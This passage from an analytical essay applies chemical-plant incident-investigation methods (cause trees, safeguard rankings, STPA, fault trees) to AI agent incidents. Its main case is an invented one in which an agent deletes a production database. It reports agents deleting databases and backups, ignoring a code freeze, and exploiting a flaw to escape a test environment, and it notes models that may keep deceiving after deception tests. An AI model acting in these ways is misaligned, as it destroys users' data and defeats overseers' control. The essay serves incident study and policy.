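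No general rule requires AI companies to show that they carried out an investigator's recommendations. Such a rule would not guarantee that the work gets done, as BP's overdue safety items show, but those items were on a list that the CSB could check. At a hearing in September 2026, the US Senate considered other ways to put pressure on AI companies. In *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, Painter (2026) stressed that policymakers need reliable information about what AI systems have actually done. Krishnan (2026) reports in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* that Senator Josh Hawley wanted developers to face the same product liability as other manufacturers. Liability would give developers a reason to fix faults, but it could also make their staff less candid with investigators.

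### The deletion as a process-safety investigation

If the company that lost its records investigated the way a good chemical plant would, it would secure the evidence first. Someone may correct the outdated configuration file within minutes, just as someone at Texas City moved valves without recording it. The investigators would copy the file before that happens, along with the approval screen, the credentials and the agent's log. They would also ask the agent's developer to preserve its own log and the exact version of the model.

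The team would include an engineer who knows the databases, a representative of the developer (the counterpart of a contractor's employee at a plant), and a leader who had no part in removing the confirmation. They would search for earlier proposals that named "staging". If the agent had been reading records from the wrong database for weeks, the company would have missed warnings similar to those from the earlier startups at Texas City.

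A cause tree starts from the loss:

- **The company lost production data**
  - A deletion command reached the production database
    - The agent proposed it, because a file labelled production "staging"
    - The engineer approved it, and no second confirmation followed
    - The agent's credentials allowed it
  - The database carried out the command immediately
  - The company could not restore the records

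The last two branches cover why the mistake was permanent. Most of the earlier codings stop at the deletion, because their categories describe what people and agents did wrong. The incident would have been only an inconvenience if the database had kept deleted records for seven days, or if there had been a backup that the agent couldn't reach. At PocketOS, the agent deleted the backups along with the database.

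The investigators would next ask which safeguards should have prevented the loss. The Center for Chemical Process Safety ranks passive safeguards above active ones and puts procedures last.

| Safeguard | Kind | State on the day | Would it have prevented the loss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credentials limited to the test database | Passive | Absent | Yes, whatever the file said |
| Backup beyond the agent's reach | Passive | Absent or unusable | Yes, apart from the time needed to restore the data |
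| Automatic block on large deletions from production | Active | Absent | Yes, if it took the database's identity from the server |
| Second confirmation | Procedure | Removed a month earlier | Only if it gave someone new information or more time |
| Engineer's approval | Procedure | Present | Probably not, if the screen showed only the agent's sentence |

The only safeguard in place was a procedure, and restoring the second confirmation would add another.

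### Whether anyone reviewed the change

At a plant under OSHA's rule, removing a confirmation step from a hazardous operation would require a management-of-change review, because it changes a procedure. Most software companies have no equivalent legal duty. The investigators would ask for a record of the decision, including who made it, what evidence the decision-makers had and which other safeguards they assumed would still work.

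A reviewer would have needed to know what the step cost and what it caught. Suppose it followed every approval and took eight seconds. At 41 approvals a shift and 240 shifts a year, it would have cost an engineer about 22 hours:

41 × 240 × 8 seconds = 78,720 seconds ≈ 22 hours

Suppose that engineers had rejected three of those 9,840 proposals at the second step, a rate of 0.03%. If one of the three would have deleted live data, the step was well worth the 22 hours. A manager who looked only at the rejection rate could easily have wrongly decided that the step was useless, so the review would have to examine what each rejected proposal would have done.

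The reviewer should also have checked whether anything else depended on the step. The company may have given the agent broad credentials because a proposal needed two confirmations before it reached the database, and that reason no longer held once one of them was removed. Whoever changed the databases without updating the configuration file should also have had that change reviewed, as should anyone who installed a new version of the agent.

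If no review took place, the company needs a process for changes in general, not just a decision about this confirmation.

### Recommendations compared

Each method leads to a different main recommendation:

| Method | Main recommendation | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Situation-awareness codes | Show the database's identity, taken from the server, on the approval screen | The engineer doesn't read it |
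| HFACS | Reduce the number of approvals, and examine who granted the access and removed the confirmation | The agent keeps its access while managers look into it |
| Categories for AI agents | Make the agent query the server before it proposes a deletion | The agent skips the query or misuses the answer |
| Process-safety steps | Remove the agent's right to delete production data, protect the backups and review changes to safeguards | Someone restores the access for a task that needs it |

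The recommendations from the process-safety method overlap with those from HFACS and the agent categories, which also raise the question of credentials. The process-safety method adds a reason to deal with the credentials first, covers recovery separately, and requires evidence that the work is done. For the credentials, that evidence could be a test in which someone uses them to try to delete data from a copy of production and the server rejects the request.

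The method contributes little to improving the agent. A developer who wants future versions to check labels before using them will learn more from reruns and the agent categories. Restricting access also has a drawback, because some useful tasks require changes to live data. The company would still need the better approval screen for those tasks.

### Where the analogy with a plant fails

Investigators at Texas City could calculate how much liquid was in the tower from flows, temperatures and densities, but no comparable equation shows what a model will do with a misleading file. *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, a December 2025 MIRI essay by a former ExxonMobil reliability engineer, argues that safety engineers usually have detailed causal models of a plant and years or decades of data, while frontier AI companies have benchmarks. The essay is about predicting risk,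 particularly of human extinction, rather than investigating incidents, but an investigator who wants to know whether a remedy will work faces the same shortage of causal models.

Testing only partly makes up for it. Suppose the company corrects its set-up and reruns the task 300 times without a wrong deletion. By a standard statistical rule, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1%:

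3 ÷ 300 = 0.01

If the agent handles 100 similar tasks a year, that result is compatible with one wrong deletion a year. The calculation also assumes the reruns resemble the real tasks, which nobody can guarantee.

A plant also has design limits, such as the highest safe pressure in a vessel. BP had set no upper limit for the liquid in its tower, but engineers could have worked one out. A model has no specification that covers every possible input, so investigators often can't say that it departed from its design. They can only compare its behaviour with a written instruction, and the company in the invented case may not have written one that covered mislabelled databases.

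Physical evidence at a plant usually survives long enough for investigators to examine it. But a developer can replace or withdraw an AI model within days, and even OpenAI's researchers could no longer use the main model behind the attack on Hugging Face. Ezell and colleagues propose secure programmes that would let investigators do reruns with the same model version in the same runtime environment.

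A flaw in a model is present in every copy at once, whereas a faulty valve endangers one unit, although other plants may have bought the same type. Sidhu and colleagues list as unresolved whether a model that fails the same way for many customers has caused one incident or many. A developer can, however, correct every copy it controls with one update. By contrast, BP's refinery in Indiana overfilled a tower nine months after an overfilled tower led to the explosion at the company's Texas City refinery.

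Correcting an AI model can hide a failure instead of fixing it, a risk that doesn't arise when repairing a valve. The ExxonMobil engineer distinguishes evident failures, which operators notice in normal work, from hidden ones, such as a flat spare tire. The agent's overly broad credentials were a hidden failure until the deletion. According to the essay, a model trained to pass tests for deception may get better at passing them while still deceiving people. That would turn an evident failure into a hidden one.

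### Fault trees and STPA applied to AI

Some researchers have nonetheless adapted engineering methods to AI. In *Root Cause Analysis of AI Safety Incidents*, Mylius (2024) used language models to read incident reports and infer possible causes. He arranged these in fault trees, which are cause trees that show which combinations of failures would produce the loss. The four-week course project demonstrated an approach but didn't establish how often the inferred causes are right. It also has the same weaknesses as other studies that code incidents from public reports.

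*Facilitating Fault Tree Analysis with Generative AI* (2026) gives the language model a smaller role. A human analyst builds the tree, and the model suggests causes to add. This seems a better division of labour for incident investigation. For example, a model might suggest "no usable backup" to an investigator who had forgotten to consider recovery, and the investigator could then check whether a usable backup existed.

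Engineers also use fault trees to calculate probabilities, which is risky when a person reviews an agent's work. Suppose an agent proposes a wrong deletion once in 1,000 tasks, and an engineer misses one wrong proposal in 20. If the two errors are independent, a wrong deletion goes through once in 20,000 tasks:

1/1,000 × 1/20 = 1/20,000

But if the same wrong label misleads them both, the engineer may miss nearly every such proposal. The rate would then be close to one in 1,000, about 20 times the calculated rate.

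STPA (Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis), the forward-looking counterpart of Leveson's CAST, avoids some of these problems because it doesn't require a component to fail. The analyst maps who controls what, and asks when it would be dangerous to give each instruction, withhold it, give it at the wrong time or stop it too soon. Mylius (2025) applies the method to frontier AI in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, and notes that all the frontier companies have published safety frameworks but none describes in detail a structured way of identifying hazards.

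In the invented case, an analyst using STPA would consider the instruction "approve this deletion" and see that it is dangerous whenever the target is production. The analyst would then ask what feedback the engineer has about which database is the target, and find only a sentence from the agent, based on a file that nobody keeps up to date. The company could have found this weakness before the deletion, without any data on how often the agent makes mistakes. After the deletion, an investigator using CAST could map the same controls and feedback and ask why the people responsible for the file, the credentials and the confirmation each thought their part was safe.

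### Causes that don't require reading the model

Neither method requires access to the agent's internal state, which is a reason to doubt much of the concern about opacity. Many important causes are management decisions, which investigators can find in ordinary records. Ezell and colleagues want information about tools, such as which credentials an agent needed and what those credentials allowed. That information helps investigators examine contextual causes, though it reveals nothing about the model. In the invented case, the investigators could justify narrower credentials, protected backups and a review of changes even if they never learned why the agent trusted the file. Replit separated its customers' databases before anyone had published an explanation of why its agent ignored the freeze.

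The objection is strongest when a safeguard works whatever the agent does, and weaker when the agent can defeat it. The Decoder reports that the agents at OpenAI used a previously unknown software flaw to get out of their test environment. Management records could show who designed that environment and what review it had, but not whether the agents would look for another way out after OpenAI repaired the flaw. This is why METR wants investigators to run the models.

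Even so, the inquiry at OpenAI left out management because of its terms, not because the model was opaque. Interviews, emails and change records, which refinery investigators have relied on for decades, could have shown how the company chose its safeguards and handled the incident. Toh (2026), in *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents*, wants the government to examine systemic failures. Congress can subpoena the emails and change records without waiting for better tools for interpreting models.
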